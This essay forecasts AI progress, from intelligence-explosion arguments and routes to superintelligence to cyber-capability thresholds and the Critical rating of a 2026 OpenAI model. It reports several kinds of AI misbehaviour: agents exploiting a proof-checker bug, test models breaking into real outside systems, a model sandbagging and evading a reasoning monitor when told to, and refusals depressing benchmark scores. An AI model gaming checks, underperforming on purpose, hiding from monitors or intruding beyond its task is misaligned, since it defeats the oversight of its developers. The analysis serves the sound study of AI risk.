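Ramez Naam poses the sceptics' question in a title, "Where's the intelligence explosion?", and it is a fair question for someone who looks only at released models. Mowshowitz, who believes in the acceleration, concedes that progress in those models could be steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models, which the public can't test. Chips may also explain more of the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in computing power for experiments probably drove part of it, whereas METR's finding about computing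 power concerned training runs.

Other sceptics accept that AI may soon do most AI research, but doubt that this would raise its other skills to the same level. Nathan Lambert, who researches language models, forecasts superhuman engineering without general superintelligence. AI would then climb the lower steps of the AI 2027 ladder and stall before the top one. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and has no bearing on that last step. Even a brilliant AI researcher may need data from hospitals, law firms and factories to build a system that is good at their work.

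Cotra would answer that better research yields systems that need much less data. That is possible, since people learn new jobs from far fewer examples than current models do, but it depends on a method that nobody has found yet.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

A company could test the disagreement about research itself by giving the same computing budget to agents working alone and to researchers working with agents, then comparing how much each group improved a model over three months. If the agents working alone got stuck within weeks, Narayanan and Ord would be right that what people add is important. If they achieved at least 75% as much as the mixed group, they would meet Cotra's standard for full automation, at least on that scale. Three months is long enough for the choice of research direction to matter, while most research benchmarks are too short to show its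 effect.

Whether the other skills follow requires a different test. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger version. The other is knowing whether a better score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to check. In the modified model, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027 if both kinds improve at the same fast rate, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

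Both versions allow rapid gains on tasks with clear answers, so another year of rising scores on Anthropic's index wouldn't show which is right. Results on work that people have to judge, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, would be more informative. If AI research is improving AI's other skills, success on these projects should rise faster as research speeds up, even in fields where companies have collected little new training data. If progress in mathematics and programming keeps accelerating while progress in those fields continues at its old pace, Lambert's forecast will look much better than the AI 2027 ladder.

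## Four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

If Lambert is right, AI will become superhuman at engineering and then stall short of superintelligence. But automated research is only one way AI could go further. In a paper published in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI, which they place at the level of a median person, to ASI, which would outperform an entire research field. Developers could scale up existing methods, find new ones, combine many AI systems into collectives, or have AI improve AI. Several routes can operate at once, and progress on one may speed up the others. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) keeps the same four routes and describes the stage beyond AGI as shifting from philosophical speculation to empirical research and governance.

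### Crossing human level one skill at a time

All of the routes would start from a system with uneven skills, not one that is average at everything. Imagine an AI with ten skills, scored so that the median person gets 100. Its scores today are 50, 60, 70 and so on up to 140, and each rises by 10 points a year. Its best skill reached human level four years ago, and its worst will get there in five years. If AGI means matching the median person at nine skills out of ten, the system will become an AGI in four years, when its best skill is at 180. The date of AGI is therefore one point in a nine-year period during which the system's skills reach human level one by one.

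Even a system with only a median person's skills could read several books in seconds, and its owner could copy it along with everything it had learned. These advantages grow as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues therefore find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, since several obstacles would have to become insurmountable at the same point. With low confidence, they think AI will more likely either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly through it to a weak form of ASI.

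### How fast effective compute is growing

All four routes depend on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends:

- Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year.
- Investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms make the same computing go about three times as far each year.

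Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. A company could then run more copies of a model than there are people on Earth for each copy it can run today.

Small changes in the inputs greatly change the total over a decade. Some estimates put algorithmic progress at six times a year, which would raise the yearly total to 22.5 and the ten-year total more than 3,000-fold. Slower investment growth would lower the total, and investment can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for ten years in anything like today's economy. At that rate, annual spending of $50 billion would reach about $477 trillion, more than four times what the world now produces in a year. The ten-billion figure is better read as an extrapolation of current trends than as a forecast.

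The cautious case leaves out investment. Hardware improves 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, which multiply to 4.5, and Genewein and colleagues assume that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Since 2023, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster, by five to thirteen times a year, though competition between sellers explains some of that.

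They call the result "cognitive industrialization". Today's AI abilities would become a cheap commodity even if the best models never improved again. More people could also afford dangerous uses of AI that are now too expensive for them. If only a government can afford a particular dangerous project today, a small group might be able to afford it in eight years, even if no system becomes more capable or more general. Costs may fall more slowly than this if useful work requires ever larger models, or if companies use most of the new computing power for research. In cyber security, attackers and defenders may both use far more AI as it gets cheaper.

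### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Nobody knows how much a given increase in effective compute will raise capability. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and some measure of capability rises from 100 to 110 in the first year. At least four kinds of growth fit that result.

Growth is linear if every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to capability. It is exponential if every tenfold increase multiplies capability by 1.1. It is hyperbolic if better AI also speeds up its own improvement, so that the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to capability. It is S-shaped if it speeds up, then flattens as it nears a ceiling, here set at 300.

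| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 138 | 131 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 183 | 153 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 367 | 185 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 1,100 | 205 |

On the hyperbolic curve, the first doubling takes five and a half years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within eleven years, so the formula gives an infinite value in year 11. This is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense, which exponential growth never produces.

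After two years, the four curves are about two points apart, so a three-point measurement error would hide the difference. By year 10, the hyperbolic value is more than five times the linear one. The linear and S-shaped curves stay close together for the whole decade, although the linear curve will keep rising and the S-shaped curve is approaching its ceiling.

The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, even though the two measures cover many of the same models.

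### Scaling up current methods

On the first route, developers train larger models on more data and give them more computing power to reason with. Performance has often followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in resources cuts the error by the same proportion. If that proportion were 20%, an error rate of 10% would fall to 8% after one tenfold increase, 6.4% after two and about 1% after ten.

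Scaling mainly makes a model more capable across the tasks its training already covers. It does less to add abilities the design lacks, such as storing long-term memories.

Data is the nearest obstacle, because developers may run out of good new text later this decade. Training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. A more promising method is to let the model search or reason for longer, keep its better answers and train the next model on those, much as AlphaZero improved by learning from its own games. This method works best on tasks where there is a way to identify the better answers.

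Money and hardware could also become obstacles. In very large systems, chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Genewein and colleagues also warn against assuming that computing power can replace good methods. Strong chess programs win by selecting which moves to ignore, since even an enormous computer couldn't examine every possible continuation. Today's models likewise gain from extra reasoning time only up to a point.

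### New paradigms

The second route is to change AI methods if the current ones reach their limits. Genewein and colleagues distinguish gradual changes from real shifts. Gradual changes include models that keep learning after release, much larger working memories, and internal simulations for planning. They think AI will need some of these just to reach AGI. A real shift might replace the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, or use chips that work more like brain cells.

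Continual learning would probably increase generality first, since it would fix one of the weakest skills of current AI systems. Capability could then rise quickly as systems learned on the job. Completely new designs are nearly impossible to predict, so this route could suddenly change the path in a way that no trend line would show.

A possible obstacle is the "abstraction barrier", an idea from Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's co-authors. Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. The researchers think a model trained on just as much text, but with no science later than that of Newton's predecessors, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

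Recent AI proofs don't settle whether this barrier is real, because people supplied the questions and most of the concepts. If it is, a single AI might be extremely fast and knowledgeable without ever founding a new science. Overcoming it might require systems that form concepts directly from observation and test them by experiment. Progress in fields that need such experiments could then be no faster than the experiments themselves.

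### Collectives of AI agents

A collective of AI systems might become superintelligent even if none of its members did. Similarly, a research institute can solve problems too broad for any one of its scientists. Such a collective could be a centrally run company or a market of services like those Drexler imagined. The head of an automated company could, in effect, talk to every employee at once, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

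Such collectives could grow quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become more than 15 million in three years.

Identical copies all have the same skills, so adding more of them increases capability without much increase in generality. Specialists could also add breadth, but Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's agent teams is often superficial, and that most of the teams' gains come from working in parallel. It is still unknown how much more a group of near-identical models can achieve than its members could separately.

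Coordination gets harder as a collective grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500, too many for all the agents to check each other's work in detail. Bad ideas can also spread. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents tried to prove difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no way to punish the cheats, which suggests that a collective may need institutions as well as clever members.

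Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. Collectives would then matter before AGI as well as after it. They could also cross a dangerous threshold without anyone training a new model, if someone found a better way to organise existing ones. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, similarly think the economy depends on thresholds in how well agents coordinate. Tests of single systems miss those thresholds.

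### Recursive self-improvement

The fourth route is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The same loop drives the AI 2027 ladder. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three mechanisms and compare each with a way human abilities have grown.

- **Better designs.** AI improves the code, training methods and chips of its successors. The human counterpart is genetic evolution, which is far slower.
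- **Better knowledge.** AI produces proofs, software and worked solutions that later systems can use or learn from. People did this with textbooks and tools.
- **Better division of labour.** Specialisation saves resources, which the collective then invests in further growth and specialisation. Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had spent his days growing food.

Better designs would probably raise capability in AI research first and generality later, as on the AI 2027 ladder. Better knowledge could raise capability more broadly, because a useful tool or explanation can help with many tasks. A system can also gain knowledge without a new design, as AlphaZero did.

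The loop could stall if nobody can tell whether a new system is better. Existing tests are quickly becoming too easy, and comparison with people stops being useful once AI is far ahead of them. Chess programs can be compared by having them play each other, but there is no equivalent contest for general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI write new tests, or judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which would give slow and noisy results. They also think people might not recognise an ASI if they gave it only everyday tasks.

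Research also tends to get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, but if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. The AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and chip factories to be built.

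### Whether hyperbolic growth could last

Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad. They expect obstacles in any finite system to turn the growth into an S-curve long before it reaches a singularity. The outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than their problems get harder.

Suppose that each doubling of AI capability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.9 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 11.4 months, the intervals keep shrinking, and the formula gives infinite capability within 20 years. If each requires 2.1 times as much, the second takes 12.6 months and progress keeps slowing. The second doubling differs by only about five weeks between the two cases, even though their outcomes are opposite.

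For growth to stay hyperbolic, the multiplier would have to stay below 2 through every doubling, including those that need larger experiments or new factories. This requirement is a good reason to doubt a literal singularity, but a weaker reason to doubt a dangerous burst of progress. If each doubling were 1.5 times as hard as the last, the first five would take about three years instead of five, and capability would rise 32-fold. Even if growth then stopped, AI could already have passed several dangerous thresholds.

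Accidents or public anger could also lead governments to cap AI development on any of the four routes. Competition between companies and countries discourages such caps, and Genewein and colleagues think global coordination may be unrealistic.

### Rapid change without a feedback loop

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because the hardware available for running models grows 2.5-fold each year and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. People already produce this growth by buying chips and improving algorithms, so the argument doesn't depend on AI improving AI.

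Suppose that human researchers now contribute 100 units of effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI contributes one unit, growing 25-fold a year. After one year, people contribute 104 units and AI 25; after two, people contribute 108 and AI 625. If AI effort grew only fivefold a year, it would overtake human effort in year 3 instead of year 2. The exact growth rate therefore matters less than whether AI can substitute for researchers, which even a million copies couldn't do if they all lacked the same research skill.

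Forethought estimates that such AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Progress would speed up most in mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. Forethought illustrates this pace by compressing the developments of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first atomic bomb test would then have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

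This makes rapid change more likely than the recursive route alone would suggest, because it could happen even if Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth are right. But the underlying trends have limits too. Forethought estimates that training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they run short of power and other inputs, and that algorithms may improve another 1,000-fold. Together, these would multiply effective training compute by ten million over a decade, or about five times a year. Genewein and colleagues' ten-billion figure is a thousand times higher, but it covers all computing, not only training.

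### Limits on superintelligence

Even an ASI would be limited by the speed of light. A message between two data centres on opposite sides of the world takes at least 67 milliseconds. For a system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, that delay is like more than a minute of human thought. A widely scattered collective would therefore have trouble thinking as a single mind.

Building things takes time, materials and energy. Experiments on living things or economies have to run at their own speed unless someone can simulate them accurately. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Some mathematical questions have no general method of solution.

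Learning also has a theoretical ceiling. Marcus Hutter mathematically defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It updates those weights as it observes the world and plans accordingly. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run it, but programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power. For the simplest of these programs, steady gains in intelligence require explosive growth in computing power, which resembles the linear case in the table.

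We can infer little from these limits about what an ASI could do in practice. An ASI would not play provably perfect chess, because no computer could search every possible game, but ordinary programs already play far better than any person without such a search. Some supposed limits may also turn out to be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how much time any program must take to solve certain logic puzzles. They see no way to use theory today to answer questions such as whether an ASI could cure ageing. For many hard problems, we may only be able to learn how good an approximate solution can be by finding one and running it.

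## Cyber capability in 2026: a dangerous level reached before general ability

In 2026, AI reached at least one dangerous level of capability while still well short of superintelligence. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of its risk scale, for cyber security. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra one level lower, at High, in biology and chemistry, and below High at improving AI. On tasks from Epoch AI's own work, Astra fell well short of the standard expected of Epoch's staff. A single danger rating for the whole model would have hidden these differences.

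### A separate threshold for each field

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies include capability thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for specific fields rather than for overall intelligence, but they differ in how they treat cyber security.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. A model is Critical in cyber security if it can build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal. A zero-day exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, and a hardened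 system is one with extra defences. The disasters OpenAI has in mind include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and a break-in at a financial institution that costs billions of dollars.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and one for automated research. None is for cyber security. Anthropic assesses cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a Californian law.

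rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the risk report has no chapter or formal rating for cyber security, even though the subject drove more of the report's changes than any other. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but still thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them. That criticism seems right, because hacking skill also makes other dangers worse. For example, a misaligned model that can break into computers is harder to contain.

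Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. For misuse, they describe how a model could help people cause severe harm in a particular field, or cause it on its own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that the company then maps each threshold to a score on a set of tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind chooses the levels through "ongoing analysis" but doesn't publish the details.

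### From High to Critical in six months

OpenAI's judgements are the easiest to put dates on. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the early scores below. They come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on capture-the-flag exercises |
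| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% |
| December 2025 | OpenAI says it is planning as though each new model could reach High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI judges that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra with stronger safeguards |

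The February model, GPT-5.3 Codex, specialised in programming. The first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability followed in March, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

OpenAI had months to prepare for High but much less time for Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it based its August warning on a few days of internal tests and the judgement of experts. Astra already existed, so OpenAI had to pause some work on it until stricter security was in place.

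The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

### The evidence that Astra is Critical

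The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests by OpenAI and by Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| The same kind of test with flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, first attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
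| Sandbox Bench: attacking software like that used to contain OpenAI's models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's tests of evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Even within cyber security, the gains were uneven. Astra got much better at carrying an attack through several stages but no better at evading detection. An attack that must stay hidden for months may not be possible until the slowest-improving skill is good enough, as in the three-skill example.

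OpenAI's most direct evidence came from tests on a hardened, widely used browser and a hardened operating system. Experts monitored the tests for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working exploits, succeeding against the operating system within 12 hours. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

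Irregular's results fit the Critical rating less neatly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found serious new flaws in real products but never succeeded against a fully hardened target, and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, "Elite". Both companies' results can be right, since "hardened" covers a range of defences and OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents. But the threshold requires success in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two such targets in its own expert tests, so the rating involves judgement as well as measurement. OpenAI's choice was still sensible, because wrongly calling Astra Critical would cause some delay and inconvenience, while wrongly calling it High could leave dangerous abilities poorly guarded.

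Irregular's difficulty grades also show how hard it is to predict which challenges AI can solve. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17% respectively, so it did slightly better on the challenges graded as harder.

### Discoveries and break-ins outside the benchmarks

The year's other evidence mostly supports the view that AI had reached a dangerous level, though each piece measures something different.

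In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, while the model's work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. By the middle of the year, AI was doing work at the level of leading specialists in this narrow field. But this was not autonomous hacking, since a person was involved, and it did not threaten a working system, since HAWK was not yet in use.

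Several models also broke into real systems by mistake. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins.

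These incidents show that a model can do real damage before a company gives it the highest rating, especially if the target is poorly defended. They also show that the danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as on its skill. OpenAI later built a simulation of the Hugging Face test and checked whether models tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although Astra was the better hacker.

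Public records of software flaws give a slower signal, because a flaw enters them only after someone has found and reported it. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. Because of the reporting delay, the total is weak evidence of when AI became capable of finding these flaws. It also counts trivial flaws alongside serious ones.

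The latest evidence is a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027. Two developers apparently reached this level at about the same time, and the public learned of it only after they had told the American government.

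### How tests give the wrong answer

A benchmark can make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is partly due to contamination, meaning the model had seen relevant material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore made a version with flaws from after Astra's training and reported a score of 39% on it.

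Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. ExploitBench counts a model's best result from five attempts at each flaw. If the newer test counted single attempts, and each had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time.

The benchmark also gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, which someone looking for a zero-day wouldn't have. A high score therefore shows skill at exploiting flaws but not necessarily at finding them.

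Other testing faults make models look less dangerous than they are. On one test of biological knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. It had refused many questions because of its safety training, and counting those refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, so whether Astra reaches the warning level depends on how refusals are scored. In a benchmark of finding software flaws, the automatic grader couldn't always identify the cause of a fault, which limited the scores models could get until OpenAI improved the grader.

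All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. ExploitGym, another of OpenAI's tests, gives no credit unless the model completes a working exploit. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 kinds of progress along the way. If a model completed four stages, then eight, then twelve, ExploitGym's method would score it zero each time, while partial credit would show it getting closer.

A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides its abilities by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

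### Testing with too little computing power

Even a well-designed test can miss a danger if it stops too early. OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had given Astra only 24 hours to break into the browser.

In the essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought's *ForeWord*, 2026), James Tillman explains why this problem is getting worse. Most current models do better when they have more computing power to think about a task. Early reasoning models seem to have improved only up to about the most computing power they had used on a single task in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

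He describes it with two numbers. The ceiling is how far beyond the training limit a model can go before it stops improving. The slope is how fast it improves beyond that limit, compared with its earlier rate. Suppose a model scores 40 on a hacking test at its training limit, and each tenfold increase in computing power had been adding 10 points. With 10,000 times as much computing power, it would score 40 if the slope were 0, 60 if it were 0.5 and 80 if it were 1, provided it hadn't reached its ceiling. A tester who stopped at the training limit would measure 40 in all three cases.

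Experiments with small models show that this can happen. One study trained a model to solve mathematics problems in short stretches, deleting most of its earlier reasoning each time. Its results kept improving when it was allowed to think more than four times as much as it had in training, whereas those of a model trained in the usual way levelled off.

The evidence for leading commercial models is less direct, because companies don't publish how much computing power they use on each training task. Tillman points to Claude Opus 4.6, which was still making progress on a software project at the end of a billion-token budget (a token is a word or part of a word). But METR found that a technique meant to help with such long tasks didn't lengthen one OpenAI model's time horizon.

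Tillman expects the effect to be especially strong in mathematics and hacking, because a model can check whether it has made progress. If he is right, a failed test shows only that the model couldn't do the task within the test's budget. A government that spends a million dollars on an attack could get a result that a tester with a thousand dollars never saw. OpenAI likewise describes its scores as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

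### An illustration of the margin for error

Even perfect tests could not show exactly when AI reaches a dangerous level, because nobody knows exactly which score is dangerous. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose a composite index like Epoch AI's stands at 160 and rises 14 points a year, and the dangerous level is 180, give or take 10 points.

At this rate, the index would reach 180 in about 17 months. An error of 10 points in either direction would shift that estimate by about 8.6 months, so the crossing could come in anywhere from 8.6 to 25.7 months.

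Suppose the company tests its models every six months. The index rises 7 points between tests, so to get a warning before 170, the lowest possible danger level, the company has to set its alarm at 163. If it set the alarm at 169, a model could score 168 on one test and 175 on the next.

A cautious alarm can go off too early. If the dangerous level turned out to be 190, the alarm at 163 would have gone off about 23 months before that level was reached. The company would face pressure to ignore the alarm, particularly if competitors were still releasing models.

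Faster progress makes the date easier to predict but leaves less time to act. At 28 points a year, an error of 10 points shifts the predicted date by only 4.3 months. But the index would rise 14 points between six-monthly tests, so the company would have to set the alarm at 156, a level it had already passed. With monthly tests, the index would rise only about 2.3 points between tests.

Frequent testing also has problems. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six because it thought rushing lowered their quality. It also admitted that it couldn't confidently predict how much safety margin its tests provided in one field. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time and has since rewritten its policy, but safety margins are still hard to measure.

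The tests must also include models that the company hasn't released. In the original example, if the best internal model is three months ahead of the public one, an outsider who tests only the public model will underestimate the company's best capability by 3.5 points. That alone would use up half the margin between the alarm and the lowest danger level.

### What rough continuity does and doesn't guarantee

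This example assumes steady progress. In its 2025 approach to safety, Google DeepMind makes the weaker assumption that general AI capabilities will not jump by large amounts as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. If that is right, developers can test safeguards on today's models and plan for the next few steps without having to prepare for arbitrarily powerful systems.

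The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities improve from month to month. If automated research delivered a year's worth of inputs in one month, capability could still rise smoothly with those inputs while a year's warning shrank to a month. Google DeepMind recognises this and expects that AI may have to do more of the safety work if progress accelerates.

It also concerns general capabilities, whereas thresholds concern particular skills. A model's average could rise smoothly while one skill jumped. For example, Astra's success rate on Irregular's Easy challenges was more than four times Sol's. Versions of Astra from earlier in its training may have had scores in between, so this isn't necessarily a break in continuity, but somebody would have to test those versions to get any warning.

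The assumption also doesn't cover compute extrapolation, because the input may not increase gradually. Someone could use 1,000 times as much compute on a task tomorrow as today, with the same model.

A real jump would be worse. In the illustration, suppose the best model scores 162, just below the alarm, and the next one scores 177. The company would learn that it needed safeguards only after it had built a model that might be dangerous, and perhaps after that model had run on its computers for weeks. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in some training and said that its largest planned run was still on hold.

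Continuous progress is probably a reasonable assumption for planning, since most measures of general ability have risen without enormous jumps, but it is a poor reason to test less often. A company that relies on this assumption should measure each new model's gain in each dangerous skill and leave a margin larger than the biggest gain it has seen.

### The second crossing, when anyone can download the model

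OpenAI can monitor Astra, refuse requests and limit its strongest cyber abilities to approved users. These protections are unreliable once a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are public, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately and train it to stop refusing.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models by six to seven months in cyber capability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that lag holds, open-weight models would reach the level that OpenAI judged had been reached on 1 September in March or April 2027. The same lag implies that they would have matched the first High model, from February 2026, by August or September of that year.

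This date is a rough estimate, because the lag could shrink if developers of open models copied the best closed ones more effectively, or grow if they ran short of chips. Even then, an open model might not match Astra at every kind of attack, since models with similar average scores can have different strengths.

The lag gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws with the same abilities that attackers will later have. How much time depends on when defenders get access. If a company waited four months to share a Critical model with defenders, and an open model reached the same level six months after the first model did, defenders would have only two months to use it. The open model's developer might have no cyber threshold of its own, so it might not announce that its model had reached that level.
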